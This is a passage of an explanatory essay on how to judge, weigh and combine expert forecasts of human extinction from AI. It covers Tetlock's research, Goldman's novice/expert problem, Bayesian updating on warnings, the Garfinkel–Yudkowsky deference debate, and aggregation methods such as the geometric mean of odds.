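The remaining basis for an estimate is subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the participants' written reasons contained speculation instead of quantitative models. Carlsmith set out his logic clearly, but his estimate is also subjective because he multiplied six numbers that were each his own judgement.

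Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't justify trusting somebody's judgement about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. On a broad mix of questions, reliably identifying the better forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and around a trillion with the Brier score.

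Their conclusion that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks goes too far. The numbers are so large because only about one question in a hundred in their example has a true probability below 1%. If both forecasters answered 300 unrelated questions about events with a one in 10,000 chance, and none of the events happened, the result would favour the better forecaster by about 20 to one (0.9999^300 / 0.99^300). We can therefore test skill at forecasting rare events, though someone who estimates the risk of rare floods well may still estimate the risk from AI badly.

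Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. One reason they give is that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, and nothing has happened since that could correct the resulting bias. Their other reason is weaker. They argue that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range, because the logarithmic score has an unlimited penalty for giving 0% to something that happens. But she gets the best expected score by reporting the average, as they accept in a footnote. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the average is about 0.5%, which is the chance of the event given what she knows.

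Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology takes a middle position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He proposes keeping probabilities but reporting two more numbers beside them, "belief" and "plausibility". For example, you might have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Judging from those sides, the probability of a star is 1/3. Belief is the share of sides that you know have stars, or 1/6, and plausibility is the share that could have them, or 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much you don't know.

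Lohn divides an expert's opinion about catastrophe into certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance, which add up to 100%. The probability of catastrophe is C / (C + N).

| | C | N | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Worried expert | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

These two people see equally strong evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it, so their probabilities, 25% and 0.1%, differ by a factor of 250. Knowing this would help them focus on the evidence they disagree about, which the probabilities alone don't identify. The table also shows that a confident-sounding figure can rest on little information, since the worried expert's 25% is based on 0.2% of the information needed. Lohn admits that experts may be no better at stating belief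 and plausibility than probability. An official who learns that catastrophe has a belief of 0.05% and a plausibility of 99.85% also still has to choose what to do.

### Deciding without a reliable number

People who refuse to estimate a risk still have to decide whether to act on it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that people have to work with rough probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options, and uses the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, but they had no large set of trials to cite. NASA officials objected, the engineers were overruled by their own managers, and the seals failed, killing all seven crew. NASA's managers had been aiming for a risk of one in 100,000 per launch, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman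 put it at about one in 100. NASA had to choose between launching and waiting, however poor those numbers were.

A decision about a precaution implies a probability. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of extinction this century, and a government considers its drawbacks as bad as four million deaths. With eight billion people alive, halving a risk of p saves an average of 4 billion × p lives, so the precaution is worth taking if p is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both above that threshold, so the government need not decide between them. If it rejects the precaution because nobody can estimate p, it acts as if p were below 0.1%.

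Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help whether the risk is large or small and that are worthwhile even if it is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development, which they think is likely to increase the risk. If they are right, the precaution in the example would not halve p. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a restriction would raise it. The reader also asked whether policies should have to work well if the risk is high, as well as if it is negligible.

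The two sides also disagree about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom, so they don't examine whether forecasts might be too low. Price puts it on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring an extinction risk would be much worse than wrongly worrying about it. Taken too far, Price's rule would let people justify any demand by describing a large enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny and that leading scientists in the field take them seriously. Better forecasts couldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about which mistake is worse.

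Individuals face the same problem when they plan around AI timelines. titotal advises them to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoid plans that would ruin them if they were wrong. Lifland agrees, but doubts that anyone can follow this advice without some idea of how likely different timelines are. His example is a student deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a great deal at first and pays off over a career. If extreme uncertainty means that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next thousand years, she should go. If it means giving some weight to AI executives who expect AGI within a few years, the choice is much less clear.

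## Weighing and combining forecasters who disagree

Most people who need an estimate of extinction risk can't audit a forecasting model or follow a dispute about its equations. They have to choose between people who know more than they do. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can do this sensibly while remaining a novice. He listed five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments that rival experts give for their own views and against each other's
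2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what other experts think of them, including the qualifications they hold
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence for judging experts, and he used an eclipse to explain how a novice can check one. Ordinary people today can only guess whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone there can see whether it happens and who predicted it correctly. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, so a novice can only look at the forecaster's other predictions. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with estimates of extinction.

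Arguments can help even a novice who doesn't fully understand them. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman treats that as a fallible sign that the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign, since well-coached witnesses give them too. Someone who couldn't read the code behind *AI 2027* could still see that titotal named specific faults and that the forecasters accepted several and moved their dates. That is good evidence that titotal understood the model, but not that titotal can predict when AGI will arrive. People seldom make such clear concessions in arguments about extinction itself.

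*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic and urges philosophers to give up on Goldman's problem. That pessimism is partly justified for extinction forecasts, because Goldman's five kinds of evidence rarely show which forecaster to trust. They can still show that a forecast deserves less weight than it seems to.

### What credentials are worth

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years testing political experts. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions on subjects such as inflation, elections and war in Korea. On average, they did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. (WNYC's *The Guessing Game*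 gives the total as more than 82,000. That is about three times as many, probably because many questions had three possible answers and the experts gave each one a probability.)

The better forecasters differed from the worse in how they thought, not in their qualifications, political ideology or access to classified information. "Hedgehogs" applied one big idea to everything and often called events certain or impossible. "Foxes" combined many ideas and were less sure of themselves. The foxes beat random guessing and sometimes beat the simple rules, while the hedgehogs did worse than both. Gardner and Tetlock think that extra knowledge helps little beyond roughly the level of an attentive reader of a good news magazine.

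Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so these results don't show that anyone's guess is as good as an expert's. This also counts against Mizrahi's strong scepticism in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, which cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock deliberately chose hard and controversial questions. Experts would presumably have done better on questions that their fields had settled. This is a fair defence of experts in general, but the probability of human extinction is also a very hard and controversial question.

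Credentials are more useful for judging parts of a forecast than the whole. A volcanologist's training helps more in estimating how often huge eruptions happen than in estimating whether people would survive one, because survival also depends on farming, trade and government. Forecasting extinction from AI involves machine learning, economics, politics and military strategy, and nobody has credentials in all of them.

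In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, Tetlock proposes testing judgement in two ways, by whether a person's beliefs match the world and by whether they are consistent and change in response to evidence. Forecasters of extinction can be tested only for consistency, and a consistent forecaster can still be wrong. Someone fails this test if they give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe, which includes extinction.

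### One warning or ten

Suppose you think there is a 2% chance that a new technology is dangerous, and then somebody warns you about it. This person gives a warning 90% of the time when a danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, is easiest to apply with odds:

new odds = old odds × (0.9 / 0.6)

A 2% chance is odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 3 to 98, or about 3%. The warning raises the chance only slightly because this person so often warns about things that are safe.

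If ten such people investigate independently and all of them warn you, you multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total, which raises the probability from 2% to about 54%. If one person investigates and nine others repeat the warning, the probability rises only to 3%, because the nine would have repeated it whether or not the danger was real.

Goldman gives a general proof of this. Once X has issued a warning, a second warning from Y multiplies the odds by:

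P(Y warns, given that X warned and the danger is real) / P(Y warns, given that X warned and there is no danger)

If Y blindly follows X, this ratio is 1/1. If Y repeats 40% of X's warnings regardless of whether they are true, the ratio is 0.4/0.4, which is also 1. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to repeat X's true warnings than X's false ones. For example, if Y checks X's reasoning and endorses 90% of the true warnings and 80% of the false ones, Y's agreement would raise the 3% to about 3.3%.

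A larger group can therefore provide less evidence than a smaller one. Goldman thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions than evolutionary scientists do, so he would not tell a novice to believe the creationists even if they were more numerous. People who study extinction also rarely form their views independently. Many have read the same few books, and forecasters who have never met may rely on the same argument by Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

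It is just as important to know who looked for the danger and didn't warn. In this example, each independent investigator stays silent 10% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it isn't, so each silence divides the odds that the danger is real by four.

| Independent investigators who warn, out of ten | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| 10 | 54% |
| 9 | 16% |
| 8 | 3% |
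| 7 | 0.5% |

If seven of the ten people warned, that would be evidence *against* the danger, because they warn so readily that about nine should have warned if it were real. A reader who heard the seven warnings but didn't know that the other three people had stayed silent would wrongly put the probability of the danger at 26%. Newspapers rarely report that an expert looked into a danger and gave no warning.

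Nobody knows what figures should replace the 90% and the 60% for people who forecast extinction. A reader can still ask how many signers of a warning did their own analysis, and how many other people examined the same question and were not worried.

### Separate grades for the source and the claim

Intelligence analysts rate a source separately from its report, so that they don't assume a report is true because its source is good. In a system that NATO forces use, often called the Admiralty code, a letter rates the source's reliability from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F if it can't be judged. A number rates the information's credibility from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 if it can't be judged. A report from a trusted agent that contradicts everything else might be A5, and a stranger's rumour that satellite photographs confirm would be F1.

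Confirmation requires an independent source, and governments have made serious mistakes about this. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. American agencies circulated around a hundred reports based on his interviews, but the reports could not confirm one another because they all came from him. He later admitted that he had made the story up.

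The same grades work well for forecasts. The Stern Review came from a capable British government team, which might earn an A or a B as a source. Its 0.1% deserves a 6 as an estimate of extinction risk, because the team assumed the number. The anonymous Tumblr critic who pointed this out gets an F as a source, but the criticism gets a 1, because anyone could open the review and confirm it.

The statement "Toby Ord put the risk at 1 in 6" is also an A1, because the figure is in Ord's book, but the claim "The risk is 1 in 6" gets a credibility grade of 6 whoever makes it. In practice, analysts tend to let one grade influence the other, so they begin to see all of a trusted source's reports as credible. Readers of extinction forecasts can make the same mistake when a famous scientist gives a number.

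### Who gains from a forecast

Novices can often discover a forecaster's interests more easily than they can judge the quality of the forecast. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may exist because companies prefer to sponsor research on their most promising drugs. Even so, company-sponsored studies nearly always reach favourable conclusions, so a favourable one is weak evidence and an unfavourable one would be much more informative.

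The leaders of AI companies can benefit both from reassuring people about AI and from warning them about it. Reassurance helps them avoid regulation and keep customers. Warning that AI could soon be powerful enough to end humanity may impress investors and recruits, and may lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. It is therefore unclear whether such a warning goes against a leader's interests, as some people assume, or serves as advertising.

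Safety organisations need donors, and donors give more when they are frightened. Staff at these organisations have often built careers and friendships around the belief that the danger is serious. But many of the technical researchers could earn much more at an AI company, which suggests that they are sincere. They could still be biased, because people can persuade themselves of things that suit them.

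Sceptics have interests too. Some work for companies that would lose money if governments restricted AI. Others study AI's present-day harms and compete with extinction researchers for funding and attention. Professors who have called the danger science fiction would be embarrassed to change their minds. Superforecasters have reputations for accuracy to protect, which gives them a reason to forecast a low probability of extinction.

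Commentators need an audience, and a columnist who predicts doom, or who calls the whole subject nonsense, is more entertaining than one who gives it a 4% chance. Tetlock found that the qualities the media like in pundits are roughly the opposite of those that make good forecasters. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he described political experts as seriously overconfident.

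Bayes' rule can show how much a source's vested interest matters. The organisations below are invented, and the reader initially thinks there is a 2% chance that the danger is real.

| Who speaks, and what they announce | How often they would announce it if the danger is real | If it isn't | The reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charity that depends on worried donors: "It's dangerous" | 95% | 90% | 2.1% |
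| The same charity: "It's safer than we thought" | 5% | 10% | 1.0% |
| A company that loses sales when people worry: "It's safe" | 90% | 95% | 1.9% |
| The same company: "It's dangerous" | 10% | 5% | 3.9% |

When forecasters announce what their interests would lead us to expect, the announcement is nearly worthless as evidence, but their interests don't make it false. A charity's warning about a risk, for example, still raises the estimate of that risk slightly, even if the charity benefits from giving it.

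Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody knows which of them are. One partial answer is to look for points on which people with opposing interests agree. If a company that sells an AI system and a group that wants to ban it both report that it can find serious software flaws, a shared financial motive is unlikely to explain their agreement. This works for facts about what AI can do but rarely for the probability of extinction, because the two sides don't agree on one.

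### Fifty-nine people at a summit

A February 2026 survey shows how much a result can depend on who is asked. The organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

People who attend such a summit mostly work on existential risk, and many of them chose that work because they already thought the risk was high. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and 900 put the risk at 1% while 100 put it at 25%. If 2% of the unworried researchers and 40% of the worried ones attend, the summit will have 18 unworried researchers and 40 worried ones. The median estimate will be 25% at the summit and 1% in the field, even if everyone at the summit is honest and careful.

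Before the summit, organisers and attendees also circulated essays about which risks deserved more attention, and these may have influenced the survey answers. Some people answered after reading them, though the organisers think many others answered first. Either way, the 59 respondents move in the same circles and read the same essays, so their answers provide much less evidence than 59 separate investigations would.

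Selection doesn't show that the attendees are wrong. Some of them may be worried because they have studied the subject more carefully than anyone else, and the survey can't separate those people from the ones who were worried from the start.

The summit's 25% is not directly comparable with the AI Impacts survey's 5% or the tournament experts' 6%, because the questions differed as well as the people. AI Impacts asked about harm from AI, while the summit's question covered every cause. The tournament's 6% was for extinction alone. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but added that such a future might not be bad. Others counted disempowerment only if human values disappeared too. Measuring the effect of selection would require asking a random sample of AI researchers the summit's exact question.

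### The case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay in which he treated human extinction from AI as practically certain. The essay contained few new arguments, but it badly frightened some readers. Ben Garfinkel responded in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), arguing that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, still took the danger seriously. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

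Garfinkel's case rests mainly on five examples from Yudkowsky's career.

| When | What Yudkowsky predicted or argued | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and destroy humanity by default | The date was wrong, so the rest remains untested |
| 2001 | His own small team would build AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
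| 2008 | A small team with little computing power would have a key insight, and its AI would rapidly improve itself and transform the world | Progress has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data |
| Early 2010s | The arguments for AI risk were strong enough to justify roughly a 50% chance of doom | Events haven't settled it, but Garfinkel sees large gaps in the arguments |
| Mid-2010s | Mathematical theorems about consistent choices help show that advanced AI would be dangerous | Disputed |

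His sixth complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

The 1999 and 2001 predictions clearly failed. Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the first, but Garfinkel thinks it still matters because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current forecast and helped to justify founding an institute. The 2008 scenario is harder to grade. A small team in a basement now looks very unlikely to build the most advanced AI, but AI has begun to speed up AI research, so the idea of AI improving itself looks better supported now than it did in 2022.

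Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked and expected that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He later explained that he had read many old papers and mailing lists, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record, and chosen the examples that came to mind first. He conceded that he should have defended his conclusion more fully or presented his post only as some evidence about reliability. After hearing a more charitable reading of the example about theorems, he also thought he might drop it.

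A selection like this can refute the claim, which Garfinkel kept hearing, that Yudkowsky has an exceptionally good record, but it can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. A fair count would include successes, such as Yudkowsky's forecast in a 2021 public exchange about whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, and Paul Christiano, who expected smoother progress, gave 8%. AI reached that level in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by two to one over Christiano's and by about seven to one over that of the tournament's superforecasters.

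The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Garfinkel that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed track record. Many people have no embarrassing predictions in their past because they never made a bold one. Ngo values Yudkowsky mainly for identifying which ideas deserve attention, and notes that many researchers have moved towards Yudkowsky's views.

Garfinkel agrees that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative but doesn't think this makes his probabilities reliable. He argues that the first person to take the laboratory theory of COVID-19 seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Someone who gets to an idea early may have become convinced before the evidence justified it, and may now be attached to it. This fits Tetlock's results. He told WNYC that hedgehogs make the most spectacular correct predictions but are less accurate on average.

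Ngo also thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident, and suggests correcting for that instead of ignoring him. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a claim 90%, other researchers give it 10%, and you think he is overconfident by a factor of two. You halve his figure and then give it 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The result is about twice the 10% you would get by ignoring him. Ngo considers a factor of two minor compared with the other uncertainties in deciding what research to fund.

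Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that the difference can be far larger. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing an engineered pandemic can save humanity in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it can do so in one out of two, which makes work on pandemics 5,000 times as valuable. Ngo replied that you can't use one of Yudkowsky's numbers without also accepting his other opinions, including that extra money for AI safety would achieve little.

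Shah's example is a good reason never to use Yudkowsky's 99.99% directly, but Ngo wasn't proposing to. Halving it gives about 50%, and the 5,000-fold difference disappears. But the result then depends almost entirely on the size of the correction, and nobody has measured how overconfident Yudkowsky is. Two failed predictions from when he was around twenty are too little evidence to decide whether to divide his estimate by two or by twenty.

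Yudkowsky has explained his reasons at great length and, as Garfinkel acknowledges, doesn't ask people to defer to him. Readers can examine for themselves the argument that developers can't reliably check what goals an AI system has learned, and its soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. Yudkowsky's record is relevant to the step from that argument to near-certain extinction, because that step relies much more on his personal judgement.

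### Turning several numbers into one

Suppose four forecasters put the chance of extinction this century at 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%, and you have no reason to trust one more than another. The mean is 9.0%. The median is 3%, halfway between the two middle answers. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together and takes the fourth root, because there are four forecasts:

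(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 3/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.0219

Converting those odds back to a probability gives 2.1%, less than a quarter of the mean. The table shows how each method's result changes when one forecaster gives a different answer.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 30% | 9.0% | 3% | 2.1% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 5%, 30% | 9.0% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 90% | 24% | 3% | 4.5% |
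| 0%, 1%, 5%, 30% | 9.0% | 3% | 0% |

The mean is right if one forecaster has the correct probability, the others add nothing, and you can't tell which is which. With four forecasters, each then has a one in four chance of being right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean on these grounds and points out that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. By symmetry, every event should get a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. You can rescale the answers to add up to 100%, but then the probability of one event depends on whether you also asked about the others.

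The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if forecasters with extreme answers tend to know more. One reply to the essay describes a simulation in which experts followed the same developing story and stopped at different times. Those who stopped later knew more and usually gave more extreme probabilities. The geometric mean gave them more influence and predicted better than the arithmetic mean.

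The geometric method has also beaten the mean and the median on real questions. Ville Satopää and colleagues found this in 2014 on 69 questions about world politics, with about 1,300 forecasters. In an analysis of 847 settled yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, it again did best, with a Brier score of 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved all three, to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122, a larger gain than switching from the mean to the geometric method.

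Events could settle those questions fairly soon. On extinction, no past results show whether an answer of 0.001% is more likely to come from someone who knows a great deal or from someone who hasn't thought about it. The median is a sensible choice when you suspect a few answers are careless or exaggerated but can't identify them. But it ignores how extreme the other answers are, so if a forecaster already above the median moved from 30% to 90% after an important discovery, the median wouldn't change.

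For extinction, there is a good case for using the mean when the forecasters rely on rival theories, since at most one of the theories can be right. But the forecaster who said 30% contributes 7.5 of the mean's 9 percentage points, so the result depends heavily on whether that person belongs in the group. It also depends on whether the forecasts are independent. If the forecasters who said 0.1% and 1% both relied on the same analysis, you might average their answers and count them as one person, which would raise the mean from 9.0% to about 12%.

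Averaging gives the wrong answer when forecasters have found separate pieces of evidence. In an example from the same essay, two experts start by giving an event a 10% chance, and each then finds independent evidence that raises it to 25%. All three averages give 25%. But each expert's evidence tripled the odds, from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 3, so someone with both pieces should triple the original odds twice, which gives even odds, or 50%. Combining such forecasts requires knowing each expert's starting probability and what evidence each one found.

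An answer of exactly 0% barely affects the mean or the median in the table, but it forces the geometric mean of odds to zero whatever everyone else believes. Seven participants in the 2022 tournament gave exactly zero for extinction from AI. Some people who write 0% are probably rounding down, so the best remedy is to ask them for a more precise number.

If the forecaster who gave the zero can't be reached, an analyst using the geometric method has to replace it with a small positive number, and the choice of number can greatly change the result. The four forecasts combine to 1.2% if the analyst uses 0.01%, but to 0.07% if the analyst uses one in a billion.

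A forecaster who really means 0% is also claiming that no evidence could change their mind. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero.
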